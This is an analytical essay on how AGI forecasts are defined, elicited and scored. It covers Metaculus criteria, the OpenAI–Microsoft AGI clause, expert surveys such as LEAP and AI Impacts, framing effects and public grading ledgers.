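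People often cite the Metaculus medians as forecasts of AGI, but critics object that the criteria leave out much of what "AGI" suggests. None of the four conditions involves work that lasts days or weeks, or learning a new job as quickly as a person does. A system could meet them all and still be unable to replace an office worker. A very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that its creator would not consider the system that resolves the general question to be AGI.

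A related complaint is that forecasters may answer the title and ignore the criteria. One forecaster who sees "first general AI system" may enter the year they expect AGI in the everyday sense, while another estimates when a robot will assemble the model Ferrari that the criteria require. The median then combines answers to two questions in unknown proportions. Defenders reply that regular Metaculus users are practiced at noticing where a question's wording departs from its intent.

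Metaculus's numbers give the defenders some support. Forecasters expected superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. That order makes little sense if "general AI" has its everyday meaning, but it is possible if people expect a superintelligent system to exist before anyone has it assemble the model car that the question requires. The evidence is weak, because only about 360 people answered the superintelligence question and adding medians gives only an approximate date. Metaculus could learn more by asking the same forecasters when they expect each condition to be met and, separately, when they expect AGI as they understand it.

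### The panel that was to verify AGI

From 2019 OpenAI licensed what it called its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) uses the companies' statements to trace a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* pointed out that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define, and that it may be impossible to measure performance at them until companies have put the system to work.

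In 2023, the companies reportedly agreed on a different test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems were able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is much closer to checkable than the charter's definition, although "able to generate" still calls for an estimate. But profit is a poor measure of general intelligence because it also depends on demand and competition, so a narrow product could pass the test and a highly capable system could fail it.

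OpenAI had an obvious reason to declare AGI early, to regain control of its technology, and Microsoft had an equally obvious reason to delay the declaration, according to The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*. In 2025 people familiar with the matter said OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get*. Microsoft wanted the AGI clause removed and withheld approval of OpenAI's restructuring as leverage, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not restructure by the end of the year.

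Under a compromise that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a total cap |
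| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not in the announcement |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API | Until AGI | Ended; OpenAI can use any cloud provider |

Under the October terms, OpenAI still had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to hope the panel would refuse. An adjudicator is most useful when the parties' interests conflict like this. But the October announcement did not identify the panel's members, who would choose them, or the test they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and process were unchanged. Without knowing the test, outsiders could not have used the panel's verdict to score anyone's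 timeline claim.

Willison read the April wording as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed this in September, saying there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" (quoted in Tech Trenches). OpenAI said the new terms offered greater predictability. Both companies had capable lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, yet they preferred a calendar date to a definition of AGI.

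Brockman made that remark at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Tech Trenches notes that this came 129 days after the companies amended their contract, but concedes that the sequence doesn't prove a motive. The amendment removed the need to convince a panel, but OpenAI had more to gain from the contract by declaring AGI before April, when verification would have ended its payments.

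OpenAI had other reasons to want the label. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree* that the company needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring it would have no significance. OpenAI could have made Brockman's claim more checkable by reporting Astra's results on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Tech Trenches found no GDPval score in the launch announcement or safety report. GDPval is closer to the charter's definition of AGI than the mathematics and puzzle tests whose scores OpenAI published, though a high score would not have proved that Astra met that definition.

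### Three other candidates

A good milestone tracks something people care about, is simple enough to forecast, and ideally depends only on what the AI can do. "Transformative AI", meaning AI that precipitates a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, fails the last condition. Suppose AI built in 2025 would have taken ten years to cause such a change, but AI built in 2026 does it in one. The 2025 system could have transformed the world, but the 2026 system did so first, so forecasters could disagree about which was the milestone.

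People who propose alternatives to "AGI" usually choose a test score, the automation of AI research, or the length of tasks AI can complete.

| Milestone | Can outsiders check it? | Does it matter? | How could a speaker game it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on a published AGI score | Mostly | Yes, if the tests reflect real work | Advertise a high partial score |
| AI does nearly all AI research | Only with companies' help | Probably more than the others | Count routine work as research |
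| AI completes month-long tasks | Yes, if someone builds the tasks | Yes, for the kind of work tested | Choose easy tasks, a low success rate or a favorable setup |

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. It tests ten abilities from a leading psychological model of human intelligence, including mathematics, reasoning, memory and vision. Each ability is worth 10 percentage points, and an AI must score 100% to count as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The paper's many co-authors include Gary Marcus and Eric Schmidt, who disagreed sharply about AI mathematicians, so people with very different expectations can agree on a milestone.

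The total can hide a serious weakness. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. A system with ten points in each of nine areas and zero in memory would score 90%, which a company could present as "90% of the way to AGI". Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions can count as generally intelligent, whatever its other scores. He also objects that the method tests each system only once.

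Other ways of combining the ten results would prevent this. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes one that accounts for how balanced the abilities are. A simple version is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean is zero because one of its scores is zero. A forecaster who names a score below 100% as the milestone has to say which average they are using.

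Automated AI research is harder to check but probably matters more, because it could speed up all later AI development. OpenAI said Astra was its first release in which earlier models had a significant role in supervising training. Siegler, who writes the newsletter *Spyglass*, thinks this kind of work, if it keeps accelerating, is arguably far more important than any declaration of AGI. But outsiders can't tell how large that role was, just as they couldn't judge OpenAI's research intern from a workload ratio.

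Task length is easier to measure, and many forecasts are already based on it. Clark announced in the title of a July 2026 newsletter that AI had completed week-long programming tasks. A milestone would also need to specify a success rate, because in Greenblatt's forecast for the end of 2026, the tasks AI could complete 50% of the time were about five times as long as those it could complete 80% of the time. Task length provides little evidence about work outside software, and measuring it takes more work as tasks get longer, because somebody has to find month-long tasks and learn how long skilled people take to do them.

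Any of these milestones would also need a fixed test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, in which the model keeps whatever notes it chooses, and 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its reasoning between requests. Both results are genuine, so a forecast of "90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" would have been right or wrong for that model depending on the setup, which few forecasters would have thought to specify.

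### The case against treating AGI as a threshold

Some critics think the term AGI would be unhelpful even with better criteria. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that AGI is not a milestone. They expect no level of capability to have sudden effects, because businesses and institutions take years or decades to adopt a technology. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would give nobody a reason to act differently. The RAND report's point about uneven abilities raises a similar difficulty.

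Experts looking at the same systems can therefore disagree by years about when AGI arrived. Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He separates how general a system is from how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach, whom Musser also interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than today's models need. Neither man has made a forecasting error. They disagree about what counts as AGI, so a Brier score could not settle the matter.

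Psychologists speak of general intelligence in people because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using the psychological research on it. However, human test scores may be a poor guide to AI, since GPT-5 scored 10 for mathematics but 0 for memory storage.

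Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for effects on the wider economy than for automated AI research, which a single company could adopt internally without waiting for customers or regulators. If such research greatly accelerated progress, the date it was automated would matter even if most workplaces had not changed. That is a reason to forecast the automation of AI research directly, whatever one thinks of the term "AGI".

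Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI vary "in ways that primarily suit the economic arrangements" of those trying to build it, and that the vague term helps executives raise billions while avoiding accountability. They cite the $100 billion profit test and link promises of AGI to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives had passed.

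The Microsoft contract supports part of this, since the reported definition followed the investors' payout terms. But vagueness caused problems between the companies, which spent years negotiating over it. Vagueness was more useful with an audience that had no contract to enforce. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reported that three days after Astra's launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived" without defining it.

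Forrester also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus had helped write the AGI score but pointed to the ten tasks in his bet when he objected to Huang's claim. The accusation seems unfair, since the bet came ten months before the score. But Marcus has endorsed two definitions, one much harder than the other, and a skeptic with two milestones should say which one each claim is about.

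### Narrower milestones and the temptation to choose easy ones

A speaker can avoid most of this dispute by naming several narrower milestones instead of AGI. For example, the milestones might be when AI can complete month-long software projects 80% of the time, when AI can run a company's research without human help, and when a robot can assemble an unfamiliar kit. Listeners would learn what order the speaker expects them in and how far apart, which is often more useful for planning than a single date. Predictions about Anthropic's "powerful AI", which combines several capabilities, would also be easier to grade if each capability had its own date.

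But easily checked events are often unimportant. A review of past AI forecasts published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, gives two examples of question sets that had clear answers but revealed little about AI progress. One set concerned the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Most of these machines run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest did not have the graphics chips used to train AI. The other concerned the number of new research papers over periods of about six months, which may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

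Speakers who choose their own milestones can choose easy ones. Suppose one speaker names three almost certain events, gives each 95%, and all three happen. The average Brier score is 0.0025. Another speaker names three important, hard-to-predict events and honestly gives each 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. The first speaker's score looks a hundred times better, but listeners learned almost nothing from those forecasts.

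Scorers can correct for this by comparing each speaker with other people who forecast the same event. A speaker who said 95% earns no credit if everyone else also said 95%. This works only when several people forecast the same milestones, so a standard would need a shared list. Speakers could add their own milestones, but they would also have to give probabilities for a few that someone else chose, including at least one that would matter if it happened.

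## Expert panels that give probabilities at several dates

Public speakers choose their own milestones and dates, so their forecasts are hard to compare. Researchers can avoid this by asking everyone on an expert panel the same written question. Two projects already come close to the proposed format. The Forecasting Research Institute has run a standing panel since 2025, and Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four surveys of AI researchers.

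### The LEAP panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects monthly forecasts from AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, and publishes an analysis of their reasons. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of forecasting geopolitical questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing a year in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The panel began with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and the institute weights the public's answers to match the US population.

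The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
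- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and when this would happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming agreement is reached before 2100, the median expert's median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

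The institute's summary describes the experts' result as a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", but omits the condition attached to that forecast. Multiplying the forecast by 80%, the panel's median probability for the condition, gives a rough unconditional probability. It is only rough because the product of the two medians may differ from the median obtained by multiplying each expert's two probabilities first.

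| By | Chance, if panelists agree before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these numbers, the experts' probability of AGI doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. The remaining 20% covers the possibilities that AGI arrives after 2100, never arrives, or arrives but most panelists refuse to recognize it.

The years from 2039 to 2065 show how unsure a typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree with each other. For an earlier LEAP question, Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 and another quarter gave 30%, a split that a median alone would not show.

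Letting the panelists decide whether a system qualifies neatly solves a problem that Metaculus and Microsoft both struggled with, because it requires neither a test like building a model car nor an appointed committee. But it makes the forecast partly about other people's opinions. Experts may take years to agree that a system qualifies, and a panelist in 2026 can't know who will sit on the panel in 2060.

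An earlier question had a worse version of this problem. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the panel, pointed out that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios, and the institute agreed to correct the wording. The commenter also suspected that the answers weren't probabilities, and this seems right. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 30% of colleagues to call it rapid, should enter 30% for "rapid" despite giving it no chance. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability of a yes-or-no event.

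The choice of scenarios also drew criticism. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* compares a sentence in the slow scenario with a Metaculus question on a general household robot, which Metaculus forecasters expected in mid-2032. Respondents who expected less progress by 2030 than the slow scenario describes had no option that matched their view.

The June summary also defines AGI differently in a footnote, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A disclosure standard ought to catch this fault. The footnote's definition is harder to meet in one respect, because it requires top performance instead of the 90th percentile, but easier in others, because it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation. Anyone who quotes 2050 should check the full question.

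LEAP is stronger on the third element of the standard, the log. Because 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first wave and the eighth, the Forecasting Research Institute could compare the same people's answers to the same question nine months apart. On a ten-level scale of AI's impact by 2040, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, shifts that a change in who answered can't explain.

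The panel also forecasts nearer milestones. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. These forecasts can be scored long before the AGI forecast can, and one model had nearly reached the level the panel forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey closed.

### The survey of AI researchers

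LEAP follows a selected group over time, whereas Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) tried to survey a whole profession. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reports on 2,778 researchers who answered in October 2023 and had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to about 20,000 people, paid respondents, kept the invitation vague so that it would not attract only people worried about AI, and had a 15% response rate.

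Respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone they saw. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. It used two milestones for human-level AI and assigned people to one or the other at random:

- **High-level machine intelligence:** unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labor:** for every occupation, machines could do the job better and more cheaply than human workers.

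| Year of survey | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Respondents gave the newest of these figures three years ago, before most of the progress that other parts of this debate depend on. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 AI Impacts described the results as "coming soon". The RAND report of April 2026 still relied on the 2023 edition.

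The gap of 69 years between the two milestones is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later milestone also requires economic deployment, but the question included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they note that people who got the occupations question considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering it, and that only the tasks question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science.

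A writer can therefore choose between two dates from one survey, and most choose the earlier. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Of the seven that gave either date, six gave only the tasks date and one gave both. Adamczewski would combine the two questions into a single estimate, which has a median of 2073. That would stop the selective quoting, but it would also hide that researchers gave very different answers to two questions with almost the same meaning.

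Superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) showed a similar gap. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave a 13% chance by 2070 to AI that could fully substitute for human labor or transform the economy as much as that would, but only 3.8% to AI powerful enough to push world output at least 15% above its previous peak within a year.

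### How the form of the question changes the answer

Even for the same milestone, the answer depends on whether the researcher asks for years or probabilities. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents three probabilities and asked for the years. They gave the other half three periods and asked for the probabilities. Adamczewski lists the median raw answers for machines that can do every task.

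| Supplied by the researchers | Median answer |
|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years |
| 50% chance | 20 years |
| 90% chance | 50 years |
| Within 10 years | 10% chance |
| Within 20 years | 30% chance |
| Within 40 years | 50% chance |

In the 2023 survey, respondents asked to name a year put even odds 20 years away, while those asked to name a probability put them 40 years away. The two forms were assigned at random, so the wording must have caused nearly all of the difference. After fitting and averaging the curves, Grace and colleagues found 17 years (2040) for the first form and 34 years (2057) for the second. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022. Sarma and colleagues say in their summary that framing can move estimates by "ten to 15 years", slightly less than the 2023 gap.

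A gap that large would undermine any comparison between two speakers. Suppose both share the views of the median respondent in 2023, but one answers the first form and logs "50% by 2043", while the other answers the second and logs "30% by 2043". Their Brier scores would be 0.25 and 0.49 if the milestone arrives by 2043, and 0.25 and 0.09 if it doesn't. Either way, a scorer would rank one above the other only because they answered different questions. A speaker who wanted an early headline date could also pick the form that tends to produce one.

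Nobody knows which form gives more accurate forecasts of AGI. Fixed dates seem the better choice for a standard, because every speaker answers about the same date and can allow for the possibility that AGI never arrives. Some respondents who had to supply years apparently expressed that possibility by entering enormous numbers. The median answer for 90% was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000. The team's curves also eventually rise toward 100%, so they represent "perhaps never" as "very late". LEAP's method of asking separately whether the event will happen before 2100 is a reasonable alternative.

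Panels should give probabilities for calendar dates, such as "by the end of 2040". Grace's team asked about ten or twenty years from the survey date, so each edition covered different years and the raw answers aren't directly comparable. Rolling periods can also hide a predicted date that keeps moving later, which a log of forecasts for fixed dates would show. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis, based on limited data, which found that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. The 2023 tasks date and LEAP's conditional median were both 24 years away when the experts gave them, though this may be a coincidence because the groups and definitions differ.

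Speakers shouldn't choose all the dates, for the same reason that they shouldn't choose all their milestones. Someone who gives probabilities only for a very early date and a very late one will look more skilled than someone who must also give them for the uncertain years between. A standard could require the same three dates from everyone, say the ends of 2030, 2035 and 2050, and let speakers add others.

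### Which numbers to publish

Most people will remember only one number from a forecast, so reformers disagree about what a forecast should state first. Here is the 2023 forecast for machines that can do every task, in four ways. The 20% and 80% dates come from Adamczewski's analysis.

| Proposal | What the public would read | What a planner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% date | "10% chance by 2027" | Decide when emergency plans must be ready |
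| Median | "2047" | Compare forecasters, but not judge near-term risk |
| Wide range | "Probably between 2031 and 2110" | See that plans must cover early and late arrival |
| Several dates | "10% by 2027, 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047, 80% by 2110" | Estimate the risk over the life of a particular plan |

Colbourn would lead with the 10% date because the stakes are high, and Ord makes a related point in his essay for Forethought. A mayor told that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't erupt just because experts also find that credible. For the head of a safety agency, the 10% date is probably the most useful single figure.

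A 10% date is a poor headline for the general public. If the forecast is right, nine times out of ten the date will pass without the event, and people who have heard only "2027" will conclude that the forecaster was wrong. Ord expects something like this to happen to *AI 2027*, and expects the damage to spread to other people who worry about AI. He also observes that most listeners think they can start complaining once a named year arrives. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compromises by comparing groups of forecasters on their 25% dates. It gives 2026 as that date for AI company leaders in January 2025, but notes the unclear definition as a weakness. Anyone who quotes a 25% date still needs to include the percentage.

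One advantage of the median is that forecasting sites and surveys already use it. But Ord argues that if a forecaster whose median is four years away says only "4 years", almost everyone will hear "between 3 and 5 years". His example was an older forecast by Kokotajlo with a far wider range.

From Ord's own range of three to 100 years, a government can conclude that it shouldn't rely entirely on one date, and a funder can conclude that slow projects such as founding a research field may still be worthwhile. But Ord uses a more specific estimate when he makes an actual decision. He thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect, and that transformative AI has about a one-in-five chance of coming sooner, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth. That calculation requires the probability that transformative AI arrives within five years, which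 the range doesn't provide.

He also divides Kokotajlo's older forecast by US presidential terms, which are convenient units for an official: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A standard with common dates would still let a speaker add a breakdown that suits the audience.

For shorter summaries, Adamczewski recommends two points instead of a median. For his combined estimate these are "unlikely (20%)" by 2048 and "probably" (80%) by 2103. Where there is room, he would also report the disagreement. The middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048, which is a reason not to treat the average as the view of the field. Two points are enough for a newspaper, but a log entry should contain more, including the chance that the milestone hasn't arrived by the last date. LEAP's experts give a 20% chance to "not before 2100", which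 matters to anyone considering a step that only makes sense if AGI is coming, such as giving up a pension.

Some planners may need a different kind of information. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which compare what is likely to happen under different policies, and triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI doing more than half of AI research. Triggers are useful even if nobody trusts the forecast dates, but they don't help with preparations that take ten years, because those have to begin before the trigger occurs.

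### The objection that the numbers are too precise

The framing results strengthen the objection to publishing distributions more precise than their authors can justify. If asking a different question can move a researcher's even-odds date by about 17 years, the researcher may have no settled probability to report. Adamczewski acknowledges that purists might call expert opinion on this subject "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree.

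AI Impacts replies that decisions about AI rest on guesses anyway. A government that rushes or regulates a technology has implicitly bet on how things will go, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. Grace also writes that the survey's figures are rough estimates, not a reliable forecast. This is a good defense of asking for numbers, but not of reporting "2047" as if the estimate were precise to the year.

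Rounding takes care of most of the remaining problem, and it costs the speaker almost nothing. If someone believes *p* but reports *q*, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-p) + (p-q)^2$$

Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points changes a probability by at most 0.05, which adds at most 0.0025 to the expected score. Very small probabilities are an exception, because rounding 4% to zero makes a risk worth insuring against look impossible. Speakers should be able to write "under 5%" instead. Years can also be round. Adamczewski says that 2050 and 2100 would work as well as his 2048 and 2103.

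Speakers who are unsure can give a range, which they could find by answering both forms of the question separately: "How likely is it by 2045?" and "When does it become as likely as not?" If the answers conflict, as they did between the two halves of the 2023 survey, an honest entry would give the range between them. For the survey, that range is 30% to 50% within 20 years, which is imprecise but still excludes 5% and 90%.

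### Can a wide forecast protect a speaker from being wrong?

An interval from three years to 100 is so wide that it is very unlikely to be proved wrong in the forecaster's lifetime. A company head or a skeptic could adopt one to avoid being proved wrong and call it humility. Ord doesn't intend this, and he warns that uncertainty doesn't entitle officials to believe whichever date they like, but the interval alone gives critics very little to check.

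Probabilities at fixed dates provide more information. Ord gives a one in five chance within five years and a median of 2038, which amounts to about 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2038. The table compares his average Brier score on those two dates with that of a hypothetical speaker who gives 60% and 90%.

| Transformative AI arrives | Ord | Bolder speaker |
|---|---|---|
| By 2031 | 0.445 | 0.085 |
| 2032 to 2038 | 0.145 | 0.185 |
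| Later or never | 0.145 | 0.585 |

Ord's broad forecast can't get the worst result in the table, but it can't get the best one either. If AI arrives early, he will have given that outcome a much lower probability than the bolder speaker did. A cautious forecast gets a mediocre score, which is appropriate for someone who doesn't know. Forecasters avoid a bad score mainly by publishing an interval without the probabilities inside it, or by tying it to a milestone so vague that nobody can say when it was reached.

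A set of short-range forecasts can show whether a speaker is honestly uncertain or just playing safe, which a single long-range forecast can't. Suppose a speaker gives 80% intervals for 20 unrelated questions that resolve within a year or two. About 16 of the outcomes should fall inside. If all 20 do, the intervals were probably too wide, since a well-calibrated forecaster would manage that only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). The opposite fault has been more common lately. Todd found that superforecasters, who are known for their calibration, underestimated recent AI progress more than the experts did. A speaker who gives sensible ranges for next year's test scores may still give bad ones for AGI, but a speaker who is vague even about next year is less credible when claiming real uncertainty.

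## Public ledgers that grade AI forecasts

People who make forecasts about AI seldom grade them afterward, so a few small projects now do. Their results seem to conflict but can both be right, because they graded different people's forecasts in different ways. In September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades well-known predictions, counted one hit and four misses among the five it had settled. All four misses were predictions that AI would do more, sooner, than it did. In October, Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had forecast and found that most had underestimated it.

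### How the AI Forecast Ledger grades a claim

AI Forecast Ledger covers what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". On 4 September 2026 it listed 11.

| Status | Claims |
|---|---|
| Hit | An AI earns a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 |
| Missed | AI outperforms radiologists by 2021 (Geoffrey Hinton); writes 90% of code (Dario Amodei); is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk); AI agents join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman) |
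| On track | Superhuman coder; AI passes every human test by 2029; AI passes the Turing test by 2029 |
| Pending | Weakly general AI; human-level AI a decade away (Yann LeCun); AGI in five to ten years (Demis Hassabis) |

Each case file in AI Forecast Ledger gives a claim's target year, something to measure, and a rule for deciding whether the claim came true. The file links to sources and archived copies, so the evidence survives if a web page changes. Two language models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check the verdict "blind", which presumably means without seeing it first. A dated history records later changes. The ledger's *The Wire* (2026) carries daily AI news, which the keepers label "not graded receipts" and keep separate from the case files.

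The grading rule is the hardest part to write because most speakers never supplied one. The rule for the Olympiad claim was easy to write because the claim came from a bet between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and the contest sets its own cutoff for gold. In 2025 the cutoff was 35 points out of 42, and a Google DeepMind system scored exactly 35. A "hit" here means that Yudkowsky won the bet, but it doesn't show that he thought a gold medal was likely, since someone who gives an event a 20% chance can sensibly bet on it against someone who gives it 5%.

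### The verdict on radiologists

Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The ledger counts this forecast as met if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, with falling demand or headcount, and as failed if the workforce kept growing. The forecast failed by that rule, since the number of US radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage.

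But Hinton's forecast was about how well AI would perform, and the rule measures how many radiologists have jobs. AI could read scans better than radiologists while hospitals hired more of them, perhaps because doctors ordered more scans or the law required a human signature. Headcount could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI, and the rule would then have wrongly credited Hinton with a hit.

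The ledger's keepers can reasonably defend grading Hinton's forecast by headcount. His advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if he expected hospitals to need far fewer of them, and headcount is much easier to measure than "better". But someone who started training in 2016 would still be working decades later, so a test of the advice would have to run well past 2021, when the five-year forecast ended. The case file includes a projection that the supply of US radiologists will grow by 25.7% between 2023 and 2055. That is more relevant to the advice than to the forecast, although a projection can't settle either.

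Two entries would have been better, one for performance by the end of 2021 and one for the advice about training. Hinton may well have been wrong about performance too, but a count of radiologists can't show that.

The two language models agreed with the verdict. Their agreement helps protect against a misread source or a wrong number, but it wouldn't reveal a poorly chosen rule if both models applied the rule they were given. Readers also need Hinton's quotation to see the mismatch, but the ledger marks it as context that the models did not verify.

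The case file's history is more reassuring. The keepers added the claim on 24 June 2026, demoted it the next day pending a stricter re-grade, marked it wrong on 2 July, and confirmed that verdict in August after finding newer workforce figures. Anyone who disputes the verdict can see when it changed and on what evidence, so the graders meet the logging standard that reformers want for forecasters.

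### A collection with no place for successes

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) catalogs forecasts from 1958 onward under two labels, "closed (falsified)" and "open". It has no label for forecasts that came true, so readers cannot use it to estimate how often AI forecasts fail.

It is still a useful source on the history of overconfidence. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, said that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". Five years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Both claims were specific enough to be checked, and both were wrong.

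Other entries depend on a harsh reading. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would "more probable than not" appear in the twentieth century. If he meant 55%, he gave a 45% chance to what happened, and one outcome can't falsify that. The entry for Mark Zuckerberg quotes him describing "one of our goals", which is not a forecast. Andrew Ng said in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future", and the Archive set the deadline at 2021. It also closed Hinton's claim by counting radiologists, as the ledger did.

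### What Todd compared

Todd worked mostly from numerical forecasts. He had joined the LEAP expert panel in August 2025, so he could compare his own answers on several questions with those of experts, superforecasters and the public.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
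| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
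| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers: median of about 2054 | September 2026 |
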